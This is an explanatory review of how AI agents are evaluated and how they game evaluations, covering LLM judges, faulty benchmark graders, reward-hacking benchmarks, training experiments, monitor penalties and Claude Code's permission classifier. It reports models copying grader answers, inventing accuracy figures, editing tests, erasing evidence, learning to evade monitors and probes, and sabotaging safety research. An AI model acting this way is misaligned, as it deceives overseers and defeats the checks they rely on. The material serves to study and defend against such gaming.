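| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Rule | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
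| Gold-state scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better than the smaller judges and roughly level with the rule, though it still passed six of the forbidden writes. Adding the policy made almost no difference to the weaker judges. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden write, but also marked as failures 40 of the 55 episodes that the people considered correct in every respect.

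Some of those 40 verdicts may be defensible. The two people had agreed to call an episode compliant if its final state complied with the policy, even if the agent had made and later corrected missteps, so a judge that applies the policy to every step would be stricter.

They adopted that criterion because they had found it hard to agree on policy compliance. In the first round they agreed on only 65% of episodes. After meeting to settle the criterion they agreed on 74%, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.31, compared with 0.69 for task correctness. No evaluator in the main experiment matched the final human labels on compliance better than a rule that calls every episode compliant, and Im doesn't rank the evaluators on this question. A policy check is difficult to automate when two careful readers of the same policy often disagree about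 what breaches it.

The study tested only two agents, both older and fairly weak models, and all the judges came from the same company. The two annotators were Im and a colleague. Eleven forbidden writes are also too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, since a judge that misses 75% of such writes would still pass all 11 about 4% of the time. The broader finding that the judge passes most failed episodes is based on far more data. Im also cites Advani's finding that, on 9,876 traces from the same benchmark, judges were only slightly better than chance at telling failed runs from successful ones.

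### Gates that read a shortened record

Im's experiment had four settings, one with no gate and three with gates that each built on the one before. The first gate had GPT-4.1-mini check each proposed write against the policy but only recorded its objections. The second also returned the objection to the agent, which could revise the write up to twice, but the write went ahead even if it still failed. The third blocked a write that still failed and ended the conversation.

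Without gates, the agents made forbidden writes in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of retail episodes. Turning on all three gates didn't change the rate significantly for either agent in either domain. The largest shift was a worsening with GPT-4.1 on retail tasks, where 17 episodes that passed the rule without gates failed it with them, while four changed in the other direction. Im ran eight such comparisons, so this shift could also be chance.

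Two traces from that group show a defect. The checking model read only a digest of the last 20 messages, each cut to 800 characters. If the digest was still too long, it was cut to the last eight messages. In one episode, the agent proposed a valid change to an order. The order's status was at character 950 of a tool result, so the checking model never saw it. The checking model rejected the change five times, mostly objecting that nothing confirmed the order was pending, and the third gate then ended the conversation. In the other episode, the digest left out the messages in which the customer had proved her identity. The checking model objected that nobody had authenticated her, and the agent gave up on a valid cancellation and return.

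About 59% of retail tool results exceeded 800 characters, compared with 28% of airline ones, which fits the worse outcome in retail. But Im confirmed the defect in only these two episodes and calls it a candidate cause. The defect explains why the gates refused valid requests better than it explains why they let forbidden writes through. Those writes probably also got through because the gates used GPT-4.1-mini with the policy in its prompt, the same combination that passed all 11 forbidden writes when it served as a judge.

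A gate that reads the database directly did much better on the same airline tasks. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes one that compares each proposed write with a set of coded rules and the current records. It lowered the share of episodes with a wrong write by 19 percentage points and raised task success by 15. It refused 33 calls, 14 of them cancellations of ineligible reservations, and would have allowed all 49 writes in the reference solutions. This agrees with Reddy and colleagues' results for similar gates. Unlike Im's gate, these gates use fixed rules instead of a model and full records instead of a digest, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters more.

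### Right results without the required checks

Even a perfect comparison of final states can't show how the agent reached the result. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a reservation she says she made that morning, and the policy allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking. If she is telling the truth, an agent that takes her word for it leaves the same database as one that looks up the booking date. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents skip a check like this and still reach the correct final state.

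They use software that translates a written policy into a small program for each tool that changes data. For every change the agent made, they replay the program and note which facts the program has to look up. The change counts as a near miss if the agent had not obtained those facts earlier in the conversation, through the same lookup or an equivalent one. They ran six models on 50 airline tasks, four times each. Depending on the model, 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed data contained a near miss even though the final state was correct.

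Skipping a lookup does no harm when customers are honest, but an agent that skips it would also cancel the reservation of a customer who lies about the date. The benchmark doesn't reveal this failure because its customers are truthful. The rate of skipped lookups also depends on whether one counts runs or individual changes. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counts changes and reports that, in successful runs, an ordinary agent made 25.4% of its changes on airline tasks and 47.6% on retail tasks without a lookup that the policy required.

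Sometimes the agent breaks the policy and still gets full marks. In a run described in *Soteria* (2026), a customer asked to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both. The benchmark counted the cancellations as correct and gave full credit, although *Soteria* classes the upgrade as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit.

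### Models that write their own tests

When a task has no tests, a developer can ask a model to write them. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 222 tasks. Each model received a task's instructions and environment and had to write a program that passes every valid solution and fails every invalid one. The researchers ran these programs on 4,993 hidden cases, including unusual but valid solutions and attacks on the check.

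The programs failed 79% to 96% of invalid solutions, depending on the model, but passed only 21% to 70% of valid ones. GPT-6-astra had the best overall score in the common test setup, passing 67% of valid solutions and failing 95% of invalid ones. Programs that checked function calls passed 79% of valid solutions on average, while those that checked the resulting state of an environment passed only 28%.

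Most of these false alarms came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. In detailed records for nine of the models, such programs caused 88% to 96% of the false alarms. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6-astra, about a third of the programs rejected everything. By those figures, the other two thirds rejected only about 3% of valid solutions, so the average acceptance rate describes neither group well.

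A program that rejects everything can look strict because it stops every attack. As a training reward, it gives every attempt the same score, so the model learns nothing from that task. As a filter for training data, it discards every good example.

In one banking task, GPT-6-astra wrote a check that allowed only the tools on a list. The list omitted a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes, and the check rejected all nine valid solutions. GPT-6-astra had tried the check on a solution it believed to be correct, but by then it had used up its allowance of test runs. It delivered the check anyway and acknowledged that it had not finished testing.

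Yin and colleagues examined 16 checks that imposed conditions the task didn't require. For half of them, no correct solution had passed during the model's own tests. A developer can catch this by using a check only after a known correct solution has passed it. For the other half, the model had tested only solutions that shared its mistaken assumption, so the checks appeared to work. Finding those errors requires trying valid solutions that differ from the one the model had in mind. Yin and colleagues recommend both kinds of test but did not measure how much they help.

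Longer reasoning barely changed GPT-6-astra's overall score. On 32 τ²-bench tasks in one test setup, the number of runs in which the model used up its test allowance before writing any check rose from 0 to 30.

### Errors in benchmark graders

People write faulty graders as well. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten widely used agent benchmarks. Seven had graders whose verdict didn't reliably indicate success, and seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended skill or fail despite having it. The table gives some of the errors they measured, including those in CVE-Bench, a security benchmark they examined separately.

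| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Leaving the database unchanged passes any task in which the agent should refuse | An agent that does nothing passes 38% of tasks |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
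| CVE-Bench | The grader counts a command that appears in a log as one that ran | 32.5 points too high |
| WebArena | Text matching ignores irrelevant additions, and an LLM judge accepts empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites have changed, so the grader looks for page elements that no longer exist | 28 points too low for one agent |

These figures measure different things. The 31 points for KernelBench come from re-examining programs that had passed, and the 28 points for OSWorld come from an actual agent. The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer show what an agent could score without doing the work. τ-bench did not overstate every agent's score by 38 points, because a real agent that looks up a ticket, finds that it is non-refundable and refuses to change it has done the task correctly. But low scores on τ-bench are hard to interpret, since an agent that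 did nothing scored higher than one based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Im's rule has the same weakness, because it also passes an agent that does nothing whenever the task calls for no change.

Small error rates can reorder a ranking when the leading agents are close together. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software issues with tests that people had checked by hand. Agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks without a correct fix, yet 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong.

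Yin and colleagues had to audit graders before building VerifierBench. They started with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and dropped 45, or 17%, because of confirmed defects. The dropped tasks included all 37 from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In 35 of these, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Of the other eight dropped tasks, five had answer keys that conflicted with the task's own rules on default values, and three had graders that misread test output or gave full credit when there were no results.

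Graders can also be too strict. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied tests for security flaws in program code. A test that people wrote for one particular fix may require the protection to be in the same place as in that fix, and so reject a program that blocks the attack elsewhere. The researchers generated tests that carry out the attack and check whether it succeeds. These tests produced 83% fewer false alarms than the human-written ones. Training a small model on the new tests raised its security score by 6.2 points, compared with 4.4 points when it was trained on the human-written tests.

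Sometimes the policy is at fault rather than the grader. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies seven of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench for which the policy allows no single correct answer. A later release of the benchmark, τ³-bench, revised 29 of the 50 tasks, including all seven, but left the policy unchanged. Two tasks depend on the same clause, yet the new gold answer permits a workaround in one and refuses it in the other. Such ambiguities may explain some of the cases in Im's study where gold-state scoring marked correct episodes as failures.

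Most of these faults are accidents that affect any agent, whether or not it tries to game the grader.

### Wrong verdicts in an agent's memory

A wrong verdict can affect later tasks if the agent stores lessons from the runs that passed. Suppose the shop's agent kept notes on the cases that passed. The lamp refund passed every check, so the agent might note that the later of two matching orders is the duplicate, and then refund the wrong order for the next customer too.

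In *MemGuard*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a memory system to limit this. After each task, a language model scores the run on whether the agent completed the task, whether the evidence supports its answer, whether its actions were valid, and whether the lesson applies elsewhere. A lesson becomes active only if both the score and the model's confidence are high enough. Otherwise the system rejects it, holds it as provisional, or stores it as a warning. The score stays attached to the lesson and affects whether the agent sees it later and which lesson prevails when two conflict.

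The researchers inspected 800 of these verdicts by hand and found 60 wrong passes and 64 wrong failures. The system blocked the lessons from 38 of the wrong passes before they became active. The agent later retrieved 18 of the other 22 lessons, and 12 influenced something it did. Six were associated with a later task that failed, although this doesn't prove that the lesson caused the failure. A wrong failure is usually less harmful, because the agent only loses a useful lesson.

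In another test, the researchers randomly corrupted 30% of the verdicts. On WebArena's web tasks, the success rate of an agent based on Qwen-3.5-Plus fell from 58.4% to 52.1%. With a simpler memory that used the verdict only to decide whether to store a lesson, success fell from 52.0% to 43.5%. The same agent with no memory succeeded 44.2% of the time, so the simpler memory had lost all its benefit.

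Those errors were random, and Wang, Dong and colleagues don't claim the same protection against systematic errors. MemGuard runs another assessment when a verdict is uncertain, but a judge as consistent as Im's would mostly repeat its mistakes.

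## Experiments in which agents game the check

An agent can pass a faulty grader by accident, or it can find the grader's faults and exploit them. Researchers study this exploitation with two kinds of experiment. In one, they give a finished model a task that has a shortcut and count how often it takes the shortcut. In the other, they train a model on a check that it can game and observe what it learns. Experiments on finished models measure the tendency to exploit faults but don't show where it came from. Training experiments can show how it arises, though they mostly use small models and loopholes that the researchers chose.

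### Two benchmarks with optional shortcuts

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that they could complete honestly. In one task, the agent receives a 50 MB log from an online service and has to list the requests that match certain times and error codes. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls. In one run, OpenAI's o3 looked through the task folder, found an index belonging to the grader, and copied the answers from it in two calls. The answers were correct, but the run still counts as gaming because the benchmark scores correctness and gaming separately.

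In another task, the agent has to train a small prediction model and report how accurate it is. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checks submissions and found that the script never opens the model file. It then submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. The script passed the submission, but a hidden check that recomputed the accuracy caught it.

Fixed rules classified each run from a log of every command, file read and file change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never gamed the standard tasks, while GPT-4o did so in 0.9% of runs, o3 in 11.8% and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. Thaman checked the rules by reading 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs, and found three wrong flags and no missed gaming. With a sample of only 50, the rules could still have missed gaming in up to about 6% of unflagged runs, which is large given that most of the measured rates are below 10%.

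*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) puts the shortcut in the data. Seven agents had to build prediction models that scored well on a public test set, and the researchers then scored them on a hidden set. In one task, each row of data belongs to an entity, such as a user, and each entity has four rows in the training data and one in the public test set. Features that the agent can learn from account for 40% of the variance in the target, an offset specific to each entity accounts for another 40%, and the rest is noise.

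A model that uses only the features has a typical error of √0.6, or about 0.77 standard deviations. Averaging an entity's four training rows reduces the error to about 0.5, because the average includes the offset. But the hidden set contains only new entities, which have no training rows to average, so this method has no advantage there.

Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, read each run's code, actions and scores on both sets. On average they classed 57.1% of runs as gaming. Among the agents, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. Kimi's rate is low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among the rest, the rate was 46.8%.

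In half of the runs, the instructions included a validity rule that told the agent not to keep any improvement that seemed to depend on leaked data, duplicates or overlapping entities. The gaming rate was 60.2% without the rule and 54.0% with it. Most of the difference came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51.1% to 59.4%, though this could be chance.

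The judges agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs. In a much smaller comparison with people, which concentrated on difficult cases, each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases.

### Why the rates differ so much

The two benchmarks have no models in common, so differences between the models could explain part of the gap. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on one and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 76.1% on the other. The benchmarks' different tasks and definitions probably explain more of that difference than the change of version does.

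Thaman's agents had to come across the shortcut, for example by opening a folder that the instructions didn't mention. Prasad and colleagues put the shortcut in data their agents had to study anyway. They also told agents to keep improving a single score until time ran out, whereas Thaman asked for a completed task.

The studies also define gaming differently. Thaman counts forbidden or suspicious actions, even if the answer is right. Prasad and colleagues count submissions that exploit a flaw in the public test, including those produced by ordinary optimization. An agent that tried a standard method and kept using it after seeing a better score could therefore count as gaming without having noticed the flaw.

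In a third BaitBench task, the labels are random, so nothing can predict them. Agents often read the test answers, although their instructions forbade it. The judges were to count this as gaming only if the submitted solution used the answers. They classed only 16.3% of these runs as gaming, compared with 82.5% in the task with overlapping entities. Thaman's rules treat reading the grader's answer index as gaming in itself.

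Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, which roughly doubled the median number of tool calls in an honest solution, from 12 to 23, but left the shortcuts unchanged. The gaming rate rose for all 13 models. For o3 it rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and for Claude Opus 4.5 from 0% to 1.2%, although the second change is too small to be reliable alone. A gaming rate of zero on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model won't game harder ones.

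Thaman also tested a hardened environment that moved the grader's files out of the agent's reach, ran the grader outside the agent's workspace, checked intermediate steps and randomized some outputs. Gaming fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while task success barely changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). No single measure brought the gaming rate below 3.8%. The main drawback is the work of finding and closing each loophole, and closing one doesn't show that the agent wouldn't exploit the next one.

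### Tests that contradict the task

Deciding what counts as gaming is easier when an honest agent can't pass the check. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. The researchers told agents to follow the written instructions and not to modify the tests, so any agent that passes has broken an instruction.

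GPT-5 was given tasks based on real software projects, with tests it could pass only by cheating. It passed 76% of the tasks when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short programming problems with one wrong expected value, it passed only 2.9%. Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models also wrote code that recognized the test and returned the expected value, or that changed how values were compared.

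The researchers then tried several remedies. The table gives the results for tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Effect on gaming | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short problems | GPT-5 falls from 92% to 1%; o3 from over 85% to 33% | No significant loss on the original problems |
| Stricter instructions, software projects | GPT-5 falls from 66% to 54%; Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% | Not reported |
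| Hidden tests | Almost no agent passes | Agents solve fewer of the original tasks |
| Read-only tests | Works best on models that edit tests; other methods remain | Little loss on the original tasks |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 falls from 54% to 9%; o3 from 49% to 12%; much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1 | A fairly small loss on the original tasks |

The agent's loosest instructions were to pass all the tests, which on these tasks conflicts with following the specification. Its strictest instructions were to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Much of the gaming on short problems therefore depended on how the researchers resolved that conflict. On software projects, most of the gaming continued under the stricter wording.

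Averaged over the models, letting agents resubmit after a failure raised success on the original software tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised gaming on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

Zhong and colleagues, unlike Thaman, found more gaming on tasks whose original versions were easier. The results are compatible because difficulty means different things in the two experiments. Thaman's harder tasks need more honest work, while the shortcut stays equally easy. In ImpossibleBench, honest work cannot succeed, and an agent may have to understand a large project before it can write code that passes the wrong test.

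Since every pass is a violation, the recorded runs can also be used to test monitors. LLM judges caught 86% to 89% of violations on short problems but only 42% to 65% on software projects. In one project, the task was to stop using outdated names for two database settings, but the altered test required the program to prefer an outdated name. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did so and said it was preserving compatibility with older programs. The judge accepted this explanation, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

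### METR's observations and newer models

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found models gaming tests that it had not designed to provoke such behavior. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated. It also disabled a function the software needed to measure the running time.

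An early version of o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, gaming was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of about 30%. METR suggests that RE-Bench was easier to game because agents could see the whole scoring function, but the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and the agents used different software on the two sets.

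These rates are probably too low. On RE-Bench, METR inspected runs with unusually high scores, then every run of the tasks where it had found gaming. On HCAST, where scores can't exceed 1, a language model flagged suspicious runs for people to review. When METR tried both methods on runs of an older Claude model, both found the same two cases, but the language model also found two that the score check missed, and the score check found one that the language model missed.

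Results for newer models are mixed. The two Claude 4.5 models did well on Thaman's standard tasks, but most of the 2026 agents in BaitBench gamed more than half of their runs. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes two cases from METR's more recent tests. An agent from Anthropic gamed a task although its instructions forbade cheating and workarounds. An internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use certain software, then added code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its result. These two cases don't show how often agents game tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers its first review of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without people's knowledge. This is a broader concern than gaming a score.

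### Gaming or unclear instructions

Some of this behavior may be a reasonable response to an unclear request. Agents given the basic BaitBench instructions had to get the lowest possible error, and the instructions did not forbid averaging an entity's earlier rows. The sample experiment log in those instructions included a failed attempt to predict from group averages, as if this were an ordinary idea. Thaman's agents received no warning against reading the grader's index, and in 72% of gaming runs with a visible reasoning trace, the agent gave an explicit rationale, often that the shortcut was an efficient way to work.

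Forbidding specific exploits can make agents less likely to cheat. Before building BaitBench, Prasad and colleagues ran a few trials in which agents had to improve a small language model's score on a benchmark. Agents cheated in none of the four runs where the rules forbade specific acts, such as training on the test data, but in four of the five runs where the researchers had removed those rules. The runs also differed in length and in the model that the agents were improving, so the evidence is only suggestive.

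In another trial, agents cheated in two of three runs, but in none of three when they had to keep a log of their experiments. BaitBench agents kept a log in every condition and still gamed most runs. Prasad and colleagues therefore asked some agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, agents gamed 56.3% with this request and 55.6% without it.

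Unclear instructions don't explain every case of gaming. In BaitBench, the gaming rate remained above 50% even with a validity rule that names overlapping entities. Among agents that gamed the same task with and without the rule, the share that called their own method invalid or questionable but still submitted it rose from 9.7% without the rule to 26.5% with it.

After o3 produced a plan to game the graphics task, METR asked it whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its actions were what the user wanted. Instructions to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference on the task where METR tried them. In a scenario where the results would help scientists with real-world research, o3 still gamed the task in 14 of 20 attempts, although METR notes that the scenario was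 somewhat contrived.

METR also found some cases hard to classify. In one task, o3 often tried to read an answer file that didn't exist. METR counted this as gaming because o3 might have learned the habit in training, but acknowledged that it isn't clearly cheating when there are no answers to read.

### How a rare exploit takes over during training

Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mostly on examples, gamed the check in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. Training experiments can isolate it because researchers control whether the loophole is present.

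In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the tests. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. The training method, GRPO, subtracted the group's average score from each attempt's score and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. It then made above-average attempts more likely and below-average attempts less likely.

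Suppose a problem is too hard for the model, and all 16 honest attempts fail. They get the same score, so the model learns nothing from the problem. If one attempt instead replaces the tests and passes, it gets a value of about +3.9 while the 15 honest failures get −0.26 each, so the model learns only to use the exploit.

On an easier problem, eight attempts might pass honestly and one by gaming the check. Each of the nine then gets about +0.9, so the honest solutions become more likely along with the exploit.

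The same exploit also works on every problem, while an honest solution to one problem may help little with the next, so the exploit's small gains accumulate. If one attempt in 1,000 uses the exploit at first, and each round of training multiplies its odds by 1.5, half of all attempts use it after 17 rounds and 99.9% after 34. Once all 16 attempts at a problem use it, they get the same score again, so nothing in the reward pushes the model back towards honest work.

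Wong and colleagues' results fit this account. Without a monitor, the model ended up gaming the check in all ten runs on hard problems, about 20% of which it could solve at the start. On easier problems, 49% of which it could solve at the start, it did so in 60% of runs, and on average about 70 training steps later. Doubling the length of the runs on easier problems changed little, so the easier problems didn't just delay the gaming. The drawback of using easier problems is that developers often train a model on hard problems because it can't solve them yet.

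A model has to use an exploit at least once before training can reinforce it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) showed how a few examples can introduce the exploit. In its task, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 3, 5 and 7 to make 22 (3 × 5 + 7). The model receives one file for the solution and another with the test, and can change both. Training rewards the model if the test passes, while the researchers check the arithmetic separately.

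Researchers first trained models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. All of the solutions had passed the test, about 1.2% of them by gaming it. The models still gamed almost no tasks after this training, but reinforcement learning then raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's gaming rate to 96.3%. It gamed by changing the test file, as it had seen in the examples. Without the examples, only two of eight models learned to game. Llama-3.1-8B never gamed to any extent, even with the examples.

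The tendency spread to other programming tasks. Of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, Khalifa and colleagues' judge classed 38% as gaming, up from 3%. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also found that fine-tuning models on some exploits increased their use of others they hadn't seen. This happened in GPT-OSS models whether or not they were explicitly asked to game the check, but in Qwen models only when they were.

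Khalifa and colleagues tried four remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and all of them brought gaming during training below 20%.

| Remedy | Effect on genuinely correct solutions |
|---|---|
| Remove gamed examples before training | About 78% correct, the best result |
| Subtract a penalty when the model changes the files to pass | Correct solutions recover and keep improving |
| Forbid changes to the tests in the instructions | About 40% correct with mild wording, none with strict wording |
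| Ask for gaming during training, then drop the request | An early fall, then partial recovery |

Removing the gamed examples requires someone to establish which solutions are really correct, but only once. The penalty is easy to apply in this task because gaming always involves changing a file, which a simple program can detect, but most tasks have no such program.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* keeps the reward and the task unchanged, but adds a penalty when training changes the model's predictions for the words of the prompt. The penalty doesn't apply to changes in the model's answers. On three tasks, the penalty kept gaming below 3%, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training, and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

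### Penalizing what a monitor detects

When no exact test for gaming exists, a developer can have a monitor look for it and subtract points. Whether this works depends partly on whether honest work still earns more than gaming. In Wong and colleagues' programming task, passing the tests earns 3 points and code that compiles earns 0.5. Suppose a flag subtracts 3 points and the monitor is right 90% of the time, with random errors. Gaming then earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average, while an honest model that solves 35% of problems earns more, at 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. With the same rewards and penalty, gaming earns more than honest work once the monitor's accuracy falls below about 83%.

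Wong and colleagues compared simulated monitors that made random errors with two real ones, an LLM judge and a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity). Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy worked at least as well as real monitors that had matched or exceeded their accuracy before training. Most runs with a real monitor still ended in gaming. As the earlier calculation for training rewards suggests, random errors do less harm than errors the model can find and repeat.

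Penalties can therefore teach a model to hide its gaming. In the runs that Wong and colleagues examined, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training. The accuracy of three other judges that were not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same runs. A developer who switches to a different judge afterwards may still miss much of what the first one missed. METR had warned in 2025 that models could learn to hide their gaming, citing an OpenAI study in which models trained not to exploit a task sometimes found exploits that were harder to detect. METR prefers to use the monitor to find the loophole and then fix the scoring.

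Wong and colleagues found that stronger penalties prevented more gaming but also encouraged more evasion of the probe. With the heaviest penalties, which were proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with a model that returned only wrong answers. Removing flagged attempts from training, rather than penalizing them, stopped the model from shifting its internal activity to avoid the probe. Some gaming still got through, and removing flagged attempts didn't help the LLM judge.

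More capable judges helped. All the judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of problems honestly, compared with 12.7% with the original judge.

The researchers then combined a stronger judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier problems in two other tasks. In one, a medical chatbot got partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The combination reduced such agreement by 23.2 percentage points, to the level seen in training without the loophole, without hurting performance. In the other, a model had learned to add invented facts to biographies, and the combination reduced this by 86.2 points. The lower threshold also flags honest work more often. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method completely removed gaming without some effect on performance,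 and that better monitoring can't replace careful task design. All their results come from one small model that wrote no reasoning before its answers.

### Whether gaming spreads to other misbehavior

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study using its own training environments for programming. Researchers gave models information about possible exploits, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents such as invented news articles. The models then learned to game the tasks through reinforcement learning. According to later accounts, they also misbehaved in situations unrelated to test scores, for example by sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developers' aims.

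Outsiders couldn't repeat the study exactly because Anthropic's models and training environments aren't public. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute with the open models Olmo and GPT-OSS. Most of their models learned to game the check, but the wider misbehavior was inconsistent.

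In one scenario, the model can frame a colleague for a violation to gain influence. An Olmo model with 7 billion parameters did so in up to 65% of trials after training on synthetic documents, and this scenario accounted for most of the increase in misbehavior. A second run with the same model and method gave 39%. The largest GPT-OSS model showed little increase in misbehavior when the prompt described the exploits. When the researchers combined the documents and the prompt, the model's misbehavior decreased.

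Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the effect more consistently with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems based on ImpossibleBench, with hints about the exploits in its instructions. The model's score on a set of misbehavior tests rose as it learned to game, but not in runs where it never learned to.

They also tested inoculation prompting, a remedy from the Anthropic study that tells the model during training that gaming is acceptable in this case. The model still learned to game, but its misbehavior score stayed close to that of models that hadn't learned to game. One explanation is that a model learns to see itself as a rule breaker only when its gaming violates instructions. The remedy protects only against the wider effects of gaming, and it can make a model learn to game faster. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it in their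 models, as Jose and Stastny acknowledge.

Jose and Stastny then tried to provide the same protection before reinforcement learning began, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented gaming as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Afterwards the model described gaming favorably and defended this view when challenged. But once it had learned to game, its misbehavior scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had neither the documents nor the changed prompt. A developer who had only asked the model what it thought of gaming would have expected the documents to work.

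## One permission classifier measured by different methods

Researchers built most of the checks described so far for experiments. Auto mode, the permission gate in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, is in daily use, and Anthropic made it the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. Several groups have measured how often it lets a bad action through, with results including 11%, 17% and 81%. Most of the difference comes from how each group chose the actions it counted.

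### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent usually has to ask the user before it changes a file, runs a command or uses the network. In auto mode, another language model, called the classifier, handles approval instead. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow a command such as `npm test`, refuse it or require the user's approval. It ignores rules that would allow arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. If no rule applies, the agent can read files and edit files in the project folder without review, apart from certain protected files. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests.

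Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains that project edits are exempt because they are routine and the user can review them through version control. It also describes the classifier's two stages. The first answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same input and reasons before deciding. Auto mode therefore blocks an action only if both stages flag it.

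The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's own prose, because the agent might persuade the classifier that the user had implicitly approved an action. It also removes tool results, because attackers can plant instructions in files and web pages. A separate probe scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones. When Anthropic included both the agent's prose and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which Claude had overstepped. When Anthropic included only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest bad actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

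This design limits what the classifier can check. If a user asks the agent to cancel her job and the agent proposes cancelling job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that number in a query or made it up. It also can't see what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and compiles the program again. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it may remove the build folder in one project and the source code and its history in another.

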